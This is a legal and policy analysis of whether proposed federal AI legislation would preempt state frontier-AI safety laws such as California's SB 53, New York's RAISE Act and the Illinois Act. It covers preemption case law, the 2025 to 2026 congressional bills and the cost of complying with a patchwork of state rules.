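The audit requirement could become more vulnerable if Congress went further and set up a licensing system. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted state rules on matters it also regulated, even where the state rules were stricter, because Congress had made the Agriculture Secretary's authority over federally licensed grain warehouses "exclusive". If Congress gave a federal agency exclusive power to license and supervise AI auditors, Illinois might lose its audit requirement but keep its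 72-hour reporting requirement.

### Can a developer obey both laws?

The Supreme Court's standard example of impossibility is about avocados. If federal law banned avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state banned those with less than 8 percent, nobody could legally sell an avocado in that state.

A developer can comply with both the federal and state rules here, though at extra cost. It can meet the shorter reporting deadline, publish a framework on its website and file a confidential one with the federal government. It can also pay for two audits, or perhaps hire one auditor to write two reports.

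Three cases about drug labels show what could change this answer. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, a musician lost her arm after being injected with an anti-nausea drug and sued the manufacturer under state law for inadequate warnings. The manufacturer argued that the Food and Drug Administration had approved its label, but the Court allowed the suit because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval.

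Generic drug manufacturers won on similar claims, because federal law requires their labels to match the brand-name labels. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that asking the agency to change the label did not count as a way to comply, because a company must be able to comply without "special permission and assistance" from the federal government. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), it held that leaving the market did not count either.

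Under these decisions, if the federal act prohibited a developer from describing an incident to anyone else without the agency's consent, it would preempt New York's requirement to report that incident. New York could not save the requirement by arguing that the developer should have asked for consent or withdrawn its model.

Whether the developer can still publish its framework depends on whom the federal confidentiality rule binds. If the rule only stops the agency from releasing its copy, the developer remains free to publish. If the rule also binds the developer, the developer could still publish a redacted version under SB 53, unless the federal ban covered the whole document. SB 53 requires the developer to describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and to keep the full text for five years.

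An audit conflict would probably concern access. If federal law let only cleared federal auditors see certain test results, and the Illinois auditor needed those results to do the job, the developer could not satisfy both governments.

### Does the state duty obstruct what Congress wanted?

Obstacle preemption, which can defeat even a state law that a company could obey, is the developer's best route.

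*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) is the leading example. A driver injured in a 1987 Honda sued under local tort law because the car had no driver's airbag. The federal standard for that year let manufacturers choose among several kinds of automatic protection. The Transportation Department wanted a mix of devices to keep costs down, encourage better technology and give the public time to accept airbags. Requiring an airbag in every such car would have defeated that plan, so the Court blocked the suit.

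The Court limited *Geier* in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Another federal standard let manufacturers choose between two types of seatbelt for certain rear seats, and a family sued because Mazda had installed the weaker type. This time the Court let the suit proceed, because preserving the choice was not a significant federal objective. The department had allowed the choice mainly for minor reasons of design and cost.

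For the New York report, the court would ask why Congress chose 15 days. If Congress explained in the act that early reports are unreliable and that developers need two weeks to investigate before informing any government, the developer would have a good argument under *Geier*. If Congress just needed to set some deadline, the case would look more like *Williamson*.

The developer's closest precedent is *Locke*. Washington State required tankers to report collisions, groundings, near misses and other events anywhere in the world. Washington argued that its requirement was similar to the Coast Guard's, but the Court unanimously held that similarity was no defense, because Congress had intended the Coast Guard's rules to be the only source of reporting duties on those matters. The state rule was also costly, easy to break by accident and concerned with conduct far outside Washington.

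The states' case could be weakened because their incident reports also cover events anywhere, concern the same kinds of events as the federal report and go to several governments. A single confidential federal channel would strengthen the developer's argument, because every state copy increases the risk of a leak. California exempts incident reports from its public records law but may share them with the legislature, the governor and other state agencies.

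New York would have good answers. Congress has regulated shipping since the country's earliest days, and the Court put great weight on the need for uniform maritime rules. A ship's captain may visit many ports and can easily miss a local requirement, whereas the large developers are few and have lawyers who know the three state laws well. Congress would also have passed the act knowing about those laws. In *Wyeth*, the Court treated Congress's long silence about state suits over prescription drugs as evidence that it did not see them as an obstacle. Congress would have been silent about state AI laws for a much shorter time, but several earlier bills contained preemption clauses, so it could hardly have overlooked the issue.

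The facts of *Garcia* help the states even on the framework, where the conflict looks sharper at first because the state requires publication of something the federal agency keeps secret. Federal law restricts the use of the form that employees complete to show they may work in the United States, and of any information "contained in" it. Kansas prosecuted three men for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms. They had put the same numbers on the federal work forms, but the Court held that this did not stop Kansas from using the tax forms as evidence.

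By the same reasoning, a confidential federal filing would not make every fact in it secret. A developer could give the agency detailed security information and describe its general approach in public, which is all that California requires. The analogy is limited because the Kansas tax forms served a separate purpose, while the two frameworks would serve much the same purpose. The obstacle argument would be much stronger, perhaps even stronger than the argument against incident reports, if Congress wrote that it wanted confidentiality so that developers would be candid about their weaknesses.

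The argument against the Illinois audit is weaker. Two audits cost more than one, but the argument would succeed only if Congress had pursued a single audit as a goal in itself. That would be easier to show if the federal agency certified developers as safe to operate and an Illinois auditor could then reach the opposite conclusion.

Some justices doubt that courts should make these inquiries. Justice Thomas rejects obstacle preemption outright, and in 2020 Justice Gorsuch joined him in calling for the Court to abandon it. In 2023, the Congressional Research Service described this as a minority view. In a comment on *Hencely*, Alexander (2026) noted that none of the opinions used the terms "conflict preemption" or "obstacle preemption", and suggested that such labels may matter less to this Court. The *Hencely* majority still recognized that state law may have to yield if it would frustrate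 "specific objectives" of federal legislation. A developer would therefore do best to point to an objective written into the act.

### If Congress includes an unclear clause

An ambiguous preemption clause could be worse for the states than silence. Since a 2016 Supreme Court decision, several federal appeals courts have stopped applying the presumption against preemption when they interpret such clauses. They include the Ninth Circuit, which covers California.

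Small differences in wording can also decide which duties survive. The Supreme Court reads "related to" broadly, though not without limit. It reads "covering" more narrowly, so a federal rule displaces state law only if it substantially takes over the same subject. A "covering" clause might displace the state incident-reporting requirements but leave the whistleblower sections in force.

Some federal statutes prohibit state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. This wording can preempt a state rule that companies could easily obey, but the Supreme Court has let states keep requirements that match the federal ones. Under such a clause, New York's 72-hour deadline would probably be preempted, while California's 15-day deadline might survive. In June 2026, the Court applied a clause of this type to a pesticide whose federally approved label had no cancer warning.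 It held, by seven votes to two, that people could not sue under state law over the missing warning (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*).

A savings clause would help the states, but how much depends on its wording. Congress could write that nothing in the act preempts state laws on frontier AI safety, or that a state law does not conflict with the act merely because it is more protective. Courts generally give effect to such provisions. A narrower clause might provide only that complying with federal law does not excuse a company from liability under common law, which judges develop through cases. That would help an injured person sue a developer but do much less to preserve a reporting duty set by state statute.

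Even a relevant savings clause may not prevent implied preemption. The statute in *Geier* had a clause preserving common-law liability. The Court relied on it to hold that the statute's preemption clause did not cover the airbag suit, but still found the suit preempted as an obstacle to federal objectives.

Where Congress puts language preserving state law can also affect what that language protects. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress preserved the states' power to impose "additional liability or requirements". In *Locke*, the Court confined this language to liability and compensation for spills, partly because it appeared in the part of the statute covering those subjects. If an AI act preserved state "requirements" in a chapter on compensation for victims, New York could not count on that language to preserve its incident-reporting requirement.

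### Do the equivalence clauses protect the state laws?

In September 2026, Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* argued that the states' equivalence clauses may act as a "safety valve" that makes courts less likely to find implied preemption.

The law firm has a point about obstacle preemption. Once New York had designated the federal reporting rule, the developer could file once, on the federal deadline, so it would struggle to show that New York was frustrating a uniform system.

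Until then, the clause gives the developer no relief, and the state agency can designate a federal rule only if it is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. In the hypothetical, New York might well decide that 15 days is not equivalent to 72 hours, which would make the clause unavailable when the developer most needed it. The California and New York clauses also cover only incident reporting, so they would not affect a challenge involving published frameworks. Illinois's clause also covers frameworks and audits.

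The clauses do little against field preemption, because a state cannot stay in a field reserved to Congress by agreeing to follow the federal rules. They might also create a problem, because once a developer in California opts into a designated federal rule, breaking that rule also violates SB 53, and the state can seek its own penalty. Arizona did something similar with federal registration papers. California could cite *Garcia*, where, as SCOTUSblog reports, the Court said that upsetting federal enforcement priorities is not enough for preemption. That argument should succeed unless Congress has taken over the field.

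Morrison Foerster's argument is therefore sound but fairly narrow. It would be most useful to a state that had already designated the federal reporting rule.

### SB 53's own limits

Section 5(e) of California's SB 53 makes the act yield to federal preemption but sets no test for it, so a court would still have to answer the questions above. If the court found some duties preempted, section 5(a) would keep the rest of the act in force.

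Section 5(d) goes further by making SB 53 give way to a developer's contract with a federal body where the state law "strictly conflicts" with it. Federal contractors do not normally get such a broad exemption from state law. In *Hencely*, the Army had found that the contractor, Fluor, failed to supervise an employee who built a bomb at work and attacked the base. The Court let a claim by a soldier injured in the attack proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorized that failure. It contrasted *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a father sued over the design of a helicopter's escape hatch after his son drowned. Contractors have a defense in such cases if the government approved the precise design at issue.

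Under section 5(d) of SB 53, a conflicting term in a federal contract is enough to displace a state duty. For example, a Pentagon contract for a model used in a classified system might prohibit the developer from telling anyone outside the federal government about failures there. If the model caused a critical safety incident in that system, the developer would not have to report it to California. It would still have to publish its framework and report incidents outside that system. The word "strictly" in section 5(d) suggests that a contract must actually prohibit what SB 53 requires, so the developer would still have to report incidents if its contract did not mention them.

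This may let a developer and a sympathetic federal agency narrow SB 53 for that developer by agreeing to a secrecy term, without any new law from Congress. A judge might resist a term written for that purpose, since section 5(b) calls for a reading that serves the act's aims, but section 5(d) contains no exception for such terms.

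## What have the federal bills said about state law?

Unlike the act imagined above, the main federal AI proposals since 2025 have dealt with state law directly, and their treatment of it has changed a great deal. In mid-2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with almost no federal rules to replace them. The leading bills of December 2026 would regulate frontier developers and leave stronger state laws in force. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

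| Proposal | Effect on state law | What states keep | Duration | Accepts compliance with state law? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | No enforcement of laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI | Laws that facilitate AI | Ten years, later cut to five | No | Senate removed it in July 2025, 99 to 1 |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Asks Congress to preempt state AI rules | No operative clause | No operative clause | No | Recommendation to Congress |
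| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | No laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | General laws, common-law remedies, rules on activities from deployment onward | Three years | No, but state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules | Discussion draft; its frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | No "new substantive obligations" on frontier transparency, audits or incident reporting | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, state procurement | No end date | No, but state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules | Introduced July 23; Trahan has since revised it |
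| Revised FRONTIER Act (late 2026) | Does not preempt stronger state laws | Stronger state laws | None reported | None reported | Proposed by Trahan without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act (late 2026) | Does not preempt stronger state laws | Stronger state laws | None reported | None reported | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act (late 2026) | Does not preempt stronger state laws | Stronger state laws | None reported | None reported | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

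### The moratorium and the White House framework

The moratorium was part of the budget bill that Congress wrote in the first half of 2025. According to Future of Privacy Forum, it covered state laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, which include far more than frontier AI. If the original version had passed, California could still have enacted SB 53 that September but could not have enforced it until 2035.

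A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions with little connection to the budget, and a moratorium on state AI laws was an obvious target. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee responded by making compliance with the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. The December 2025 executive order later directed the Commerce Department to attempt something similar without Congress.

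The Senate was probably less united than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. But the vote did show that a moratorium with no federal safeguards had become very hard to defend.

Supporters tried again in November. President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In a letter, the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) opposed any attempt to add a moratorium to the annual defense bill, and Congress passed the bill without one.

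The December executive order also directed White House officials to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI rules, except those on child safety, data-center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a seven-point legislative framework. The framework called for federal preemption to protect innovation and competitiveness, according to The Daily Perspective's *Trump's AI Framework Aims to Weaken State Laws* (2026). Blackburn released a draft bill the same month. It would have limited state regulation of AI development while keeping some state consumer-protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The next proposal was based on this separation of development from use.

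### The June draft's clause

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), describes the Great American AI Act as a compromise between Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had wanted more oversight of AI. In his account, Obernolte accepted substantial federal rules and Trahan accepted broad preemption. Bullock considers the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thinks its preemption clause would make it harmful on balance.

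Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does with a model before deploying it. The draft's examples are choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as the developer of the new version.

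The exemptions are broad. States could keep laws of "general applicability", which the section does not define but which would normally include an ordinary consumer-fraud statute. They could also keep common-law remedies, so an injured person could sue a developer for negligence, perhaps even over how it trained the model. And they could regulate activities "occurring upon or after" deployment, including how companies offer, distribute and use AI products.

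The clause would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. SB 53 would probably stay on the books during that time, and California could start enforcing it again afterwards. The draft's federal audit program would expire on the same day.

One problem with the clause is that it covers "any" AI model, while the draft's duties on transparency and incidents apply only to developers of frontier models with more than $50 million in annual revenue. For example, a lab that trained a frontier model with investors' money might earn only $20 million a year. SB 53 requires such a lab to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The June draft could have cancelled those state duties without replacing them with federal ones.

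States would have kept a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could sue developers that broke the federal rules. For the audit rules, the US Attorney General could take over in practice, because a federal lawsuit would block or pause a state one over the same violation. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident and audit reports, so a developer would file once and several governments could read the report. But the duty would be federal, and nothing a developer did to comply with Illinois or New York law would count toward it.

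State lawmakers from both parties quickly objected. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that on June 16 more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption.

### What does "specifically regulating" mean?

Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles its meaning. He places it between the broad "relating to" and the narrower wording of the CAN-SPAM Act, the 2003 federal law on commercial email. That act displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate such email, so a court looks at the state law's own text.

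Because the June draft does not use "expressly", Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice. A law written as a rule about deployment would still be preempted if it mainly served to regulate development, or if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models.

His main authority is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned a different California pig law from the one in *Ross*. California required slaughterhouses to put down animals that could not walk and banned them from selling the meat. Federal rules allowed some of those pigs to be slaughtered for food after an inspection, and the Federal Meat Inspection Act barred states from adding requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that the sales ban, at least, applied only after slaughter. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the ban "functions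 as a command to slaughterhouses." Otherwise, a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in any other way.

Bullock doubts that a court would read the clause as displacing only SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois Act and later laws of the same kind. He would welcome that result, because Congress would be replacing state rules on transparency, incidents and audits with federal rules on the same subjects.

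Bullock reads the clause as preempting a much wider range of state laws. He thinks it would almost certainly preempt Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. He also lists Colorado's replacement for its discrimination law and some California privacy rules on automated decisions. The draft had no federal equivalent for most of these. He worries even more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as models become more capable and their risks harder to deny.

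He is probably right that the clause would reach beyond the three frontier laws. The Texas ban, for instance, refers to the development of AI systems, so even a court that looked only at its wording might find it preempted. His argument from the meat case is weaker. He acknowledges that the federal laws in his precedents used broader language than "specifically regulating". The June draft also states that its purpose is to preempt state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, and the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office uses the same words. A judge could take "targeting" to mean that a law's aim matters as well as its effects.

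### SB 53 under the two readings

On either reading, SB 53 would lose its central requirement, the frontier AI framework. The framework deals largely with testing and release decisions, which is very close to the draft's definition of development. California can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, so the law regulates conduct before release as well as disclosure.

The transparency report is a closer case, because it is due when the developer releases a model and the draft preserves laws about offering one. If the court looked at the wording, California could probably still require basic facts such as a model's intended uses. The summaries of risk assessments would be more likely to be preempted, since they concern testing before release. Bullock's test might help the state here, because a developer can summarize whatever testing it did without changing how it tests.

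The clause might require incident reports to be handled differently before and after deployment. California could still ask for a report if a released model deceived its developer, but the clause could block that request if the model were still in training, even though the developer might learn more from that incident. This result was probably unintended.

Whether California could keep requiring summaries of risk from internal use depends on the meaning of "deploy", which the June draft defines twice. For the federal duties, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party, but for the preemption clause, making it "available for use" is enough. A model used only by the company's own engineers could therefore count as deployed under the second definition, and California could keep requiring the summaries. A developer would reply that Congress meant release to the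 public in both definitions.

SB 53's whistleblower protections look safest from preemption because they govern how a company treats its employees. Their survival would matter because, as Bullock notes, the draft's own whistleblower section protected only people who reported violations of federal law. An employee who reported a serious danger that broke no federal law would still have needed California's protection.

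### A chatbot law that requires retraining

Suppose a state bans companies from offering minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm. A company adds a filter that checks each answer, but the filter misses too many harmful ones, so the only reliable solution is to retrain the model.

On the narrower reading, the law survives, as DLA Piper expected chatbot laws generally would, because it governs what companies offer to the public. On a functional reading, the state has in effect ordered the company to retrain its model, and retraining is development. The company would argue that California's sales ban similarly controlled how slaughterhouses operated.

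Bullock puts laws like this, including Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, among those that the clause "might (or might not)" preempt. The state would have a better case than California had in *National Meat*, because the clause in that case contained no exemption for rules about sales, whereas the June draft provides that "nothing in this section" preempts laws on offering AI products. If a court applied the reasoning of *National Meat* in full, that exemption would protect few laws, since almost any rule about a chatbot's behavior can affect its training.

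The form of the state law might also matter. In *National Meat* the Court remarked that a ban on slaughtering horses for food would be different because it works "at a remove" from the way slaughterhouses operate. A complete ban on offering companion chatbots to children would be similar, since a company could comply by checking ages, without changing the model. A law that allows such chatbots only if they behave in a certain way is closer to the sales ban.

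The functional reading would also make the result depend on current technology. If someone invented a better filter in 2028, companies could comply without retraining and the argument for preemption would weaken. In the meantime, a company challenging the law would have to persuade a judge that its own safety filters did not work well. The state would probably win, but the lawsuit could easily take up much of the clause's three years.

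### The FRONTIER Act of July

Seven weeks after the draft's release, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

The new clause, section 9, no longer depended on where development ends. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and independent verification, or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). These are the main subjects of the bill's own rules, so the clause was close to the like-for-like exchange that Bullock had said would be reasonable. The bill also expressly preserved laws protecting minors, so the chatbot law above would survive,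 however the company had to comply with it.

The June clause would have ended after three years, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out that the July clause had no end date. The group also warned that courts might apply the July clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The official summary's wording allows that reading. "Catastrophic-risk" clearly limits "transparency", but a reader could take "incident reporting" to cover incidents of any kind. A state law requiring developers of medical AI to report injuries to patients might then be preempted.

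The word "new" is harder to interpret. If it means obligations that states adopt after the federal act, SB 53 and the other two laws would survive, but the states could not strengthen them. New York's office could enforce the RAISE Act as written but might lose the power to add reporting rules. It is unclear whether the Illinois audit duty would count as new, because the legislature created it in 2026 but the audit would start in 2028, possibly after the federal act. If "new" instead means anything beyond what the federal act requires, the clause would also apply to existing laws.

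Trahan's office clearly intended the second result, since its summary names all three state laws as the clause's targets. But the Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, wrote that the bill would take precedence over "new state laws". A court would start with the words of the statute and might give a sponsor's summary little weight. If so, California could keep SB 53 even though the bill's sponsors wrote the clause to displace it. Congress could fix this ambiguity in one sentence by naming the state laws or giving a cutoff date.

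Whether the preemption clause cancels existing state laws would matter most in the first year. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the private auditing market would take years to develop. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also gives large developers up to a year to publish their first federal framework. If the clause cancelled existing state laws, which would otherwise fill the gap, there could be many months when no government required a framework.

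The July bill also measures size differently from the states. To count as a large frontier developer, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI would have to publish a framework under SB 53 but not under the FRONTIER Act. If the federal clause covered existing laws, that company would no longer have to publish one.

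### Why the latest bills keep stronger state laws

By September the Senate was working on a framework of its own. In a letter to its leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked for a strong federal floor that states could exceed. The signers ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. They cited that summer's incidents involving AI agents and warned Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

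The three leading bills match that request, at least on state law. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

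The simplest explanation for the change is that the sponsors no longer have to offer preemption to win Republican support. In June, preemption was Obernolte's main condition. Trahan has said she is still talking to him, but he is not on her revised bill. Democrats had also won the midterm elections in November, so they had less reason to offer the concession in advance. The SAFE AI Act does not fit this explanation perfectly, because Maloy, a Republican, supports it without preemption. But she is only one member, and the draft is a long way from a vote.

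Keeping the state laws would also avoid a gap in regulation. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the Act were enacted in July 2027 and cancelled the state laws that day, it would remove rules already in force long before most of the federal replacements began in January 2029.

Preserving "stronger" state laws is difficult because someone has to decide which law is stronger. A 72-hour deadline for incident reports is clearly stricter than a 15-day one. But if a federal act required a detailed confidential framework and California required a shorter public one, it would be unclear which was stronger, since the regulator would learn more from the federal framework and the public would learn more from California's. A clause preserving all state frontier laws would avoid the comparison but, as in *Geier*, might not prevent obstacle preemption.

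### What the midterms change

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed expires with it. H.R. 9925 and the bills of late 2026 would have to be reintroduced under new numbers. Republicans could still try to attach preemption to a must-pass bill in the remaining weeks, but the Senate's record on such attempts is discouraging for them.

From January, Democrats will control both chambers and the committees that decide which AI bills advance. In June, Axios expected that if Democrats won the House, their framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the main basis for legislation. The 2025 moratorium now looks very unlikely to return. Narrow preemption is more plausible, because three House Democrats, including Trahan, sponsored the July bill.

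However, Democrats cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto any bill, which takes two-thirds of each chamber to override. He has repeatedly asked for a single federal standard, so he may not sign a bill that leaves three state regimes in place unless he gets some concession, most obviously preemption. Jung argued in June that preempting state AI laws would require bipartisan compromise, and after the midterms, a federal frontier law that preserves them would require it too.

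If the two sides make a deal, it could resemble the July clause with an end date and a clear statement about existing laws. Congress could also delay preemption until the federal rules are working. The current bills show where Democrats will start negotiating, but they are weak evidence of what a final law would contain.

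## Should federal rules replace state rules, or only set a minimum?

Congress has three options: a federal ceiling that state rules cannot exceed, a federal floor that they can exceed, or a one-to-one exchange. The exchange removes a state duty only where Congress creates a federal duty on the same subject, so it works as a ceiling on those subjects and leaves all others to the states.

Most participants want some kind of federal law, but they disagree about what should happen to the state laws afterwards. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act in July, he said that Congress and the President should be passing similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, opposed the preemption in the June draft, but its senior policy manager argued in Fortune (2026) that a federal framework would give developers the clear legal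 obligations they lack.

### The case for a ceiling

A developer trains one model and releases it everywhere, so the strictest state's rules effectively apply to the whole country. The dangers, such as an engineered virus, also cross state lines, and the federal government has the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories to deal with them. If Congress sets up a competent national regulator, a state agency that asks the same companies for the same documents adds cost and a risk of contradictory orders without making anyone much safer.

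The White House is the most prominent supporter of this view. Jung quotes its March framework as asking Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens". That wording could spare some laws, but the exceptions in the December 2025 order did not include frontier safety. In Congress, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would sign a preemption bill. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, said in October that there would be no compromise unless Senator Maria Cantwell got serious about preempting state frontier laws. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee in January, had just published a framework that called for constant oversight of frontier models but did not discuss preemption.

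### The case for a floor

If federal rules set only a minimum, state laws remain as a backup. California could still enforce SB 53 if the federal regulator were slow or unwilling to act, and a state legislature could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress, which has yet to pass a frontier AI statute. People in the 47 states without their own frontier AI law would still gain the federal minimum.

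Representatives Beyer and Jacobs said in the fall that they disliked the FRONTIER Act because of its preemption. Their own SAFE AI Act leaves preemption out. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, has denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general asked congressional leaders to reject a federal ban on state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in a June statement (MacKenzie) that the Great American AI Act would turn a floor into a ceiling.

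Trahan has moved toward setting only a federal minimum. Her June and July texts both preempted state frontier AI laws. Her updated FRONTIER Act, whose summary Targeted News Service dates to November 19, leaves stronger state laws in place.

### The case for a one-to-one exchange

In the exchange Bullock describes, robust federal rules on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reports would replace state laws on those subjects. Developers would get one rule for each subject, and states could still regulate whatever Congress had not. He calls this "a very reasonable compromise" and thinks most of the AI safety community would support it or at least stop opposing it.

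The July FRONTIER Act came close to this standard. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says its clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". The June draft did not meet the standard. The same office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists two other California laws that the draft would have preempted. AB 2013, the training-data law, covers developers of any size, and the draft would have exempted smaller ones entirely. SB 942 requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate, and the draft would have replaced that duty with voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

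A federal law that preempts state rules only on the subjects it covers can still be weaker than the rules it replaces. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, proposed a stricter test in a statement carried by ArcaMax: a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Anthropic's recent proposal shows why comparing subjects alone is not enough. The company supported the Illinois bill, and in June it argued that courts should construe preemption "narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft would preempt all three state frontier laws and spare child-safety laws. It would also require outside evaluators to assess developers,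 but let those evaluators certify themselves.

The draft would nominally give the Illinois audit a federal counterpart. The Illinois Act does not license auditors either, so little might be lost at first. But no state could improve the audit afterwards, and neither could the Commerce Department, because the draft would never allow it to set standards for evaluators. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Anthropic therefore seems to want Congress to displace the state frontier laws, but it is unclear how much else would be displaced.

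OpenAI's position is less clear. It also supported the Illinois bill, and in April its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that the federal government was well positioned to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel" by keeping their laws aligned. OpenAI apparently prefers a single federal regime but can accept state laws that match.

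Exchanging state rules for federal ones also depends on Congress writing the federal requirements as carefully as the preemption clause. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a policy blueprint from a frontier developer and found that it specified preemption far more fully than the methods for measuring risk. Under a law written that way, a state would give up a duty already in operation for a federal one that was only outlined.

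### What does the patchwork cost?

The usual argument against keeping the state laws is cost. In a release from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who backed the June draft and the July bill, praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state" patchwork. But only three states have frontier laws, and all three wrote theirs from the same template.

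Reporting to three states duplicates paperwork. On the default schedule, a large developer will send them 12 summaries of internal-use risk a year, where a single regulator would need four, though most of the extra summaries could be near-copies. Each critical safety incident will require four reports, because Illinois requires one for its agency and another for its attorney general. New York and Illinois will also each require an ownership statement and a share of their costs. The yearly Illinois audit is the expensive item, but it is not duplication, since no other state requires one. The July FRONTIER Act also included a yearly audit, so replacing the state laws with that bill would not have saved developers the expense.

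Advocates of a single standard often don't estimate how much it costs to comply with several states' laws. Neither Jung's article nor the June FAQ from Trahan's office gives such an estimate for a frontier developer. One large figure in debates about patchworks of state laws comes from privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated that 50 separate state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, counting what each state's law would cost businesses outside that state.

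That estimate is of little use for frontier AI. It was based on every state legislating, and privacy laws apply to a huge number of ordinary businesses, whereas most frontier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If a company just over that threshold spent $5 million a year on duplicate filings, which seems high for a few dozen similar documents, the cost would be about 1 percent of its revenue. The share would be far smaller for the largest developers.

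The cost argument is stronger when applied to future state laws. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and the Michigan bill would require third-party evaluations. In October, Hashim expected stronger state laws soon. Filing a sixth copy of a report costs little, but a second state with its own audit standard could double the cost of the most expensive duty. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained in May that Illinois was asking private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standard. If five states each required such audits under different rules, developers would have good reason to object.

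States could also disagree about whether a model should exist. Lau and colleagues report that Florida is seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida won, one state could halt work on a product used in all 50, even if federal evaluators had found it safe. The case for replacing state rules is much stronger here than for reporting requirements, because a developer can send reports to several governments but cannot both stop and continue a training run.

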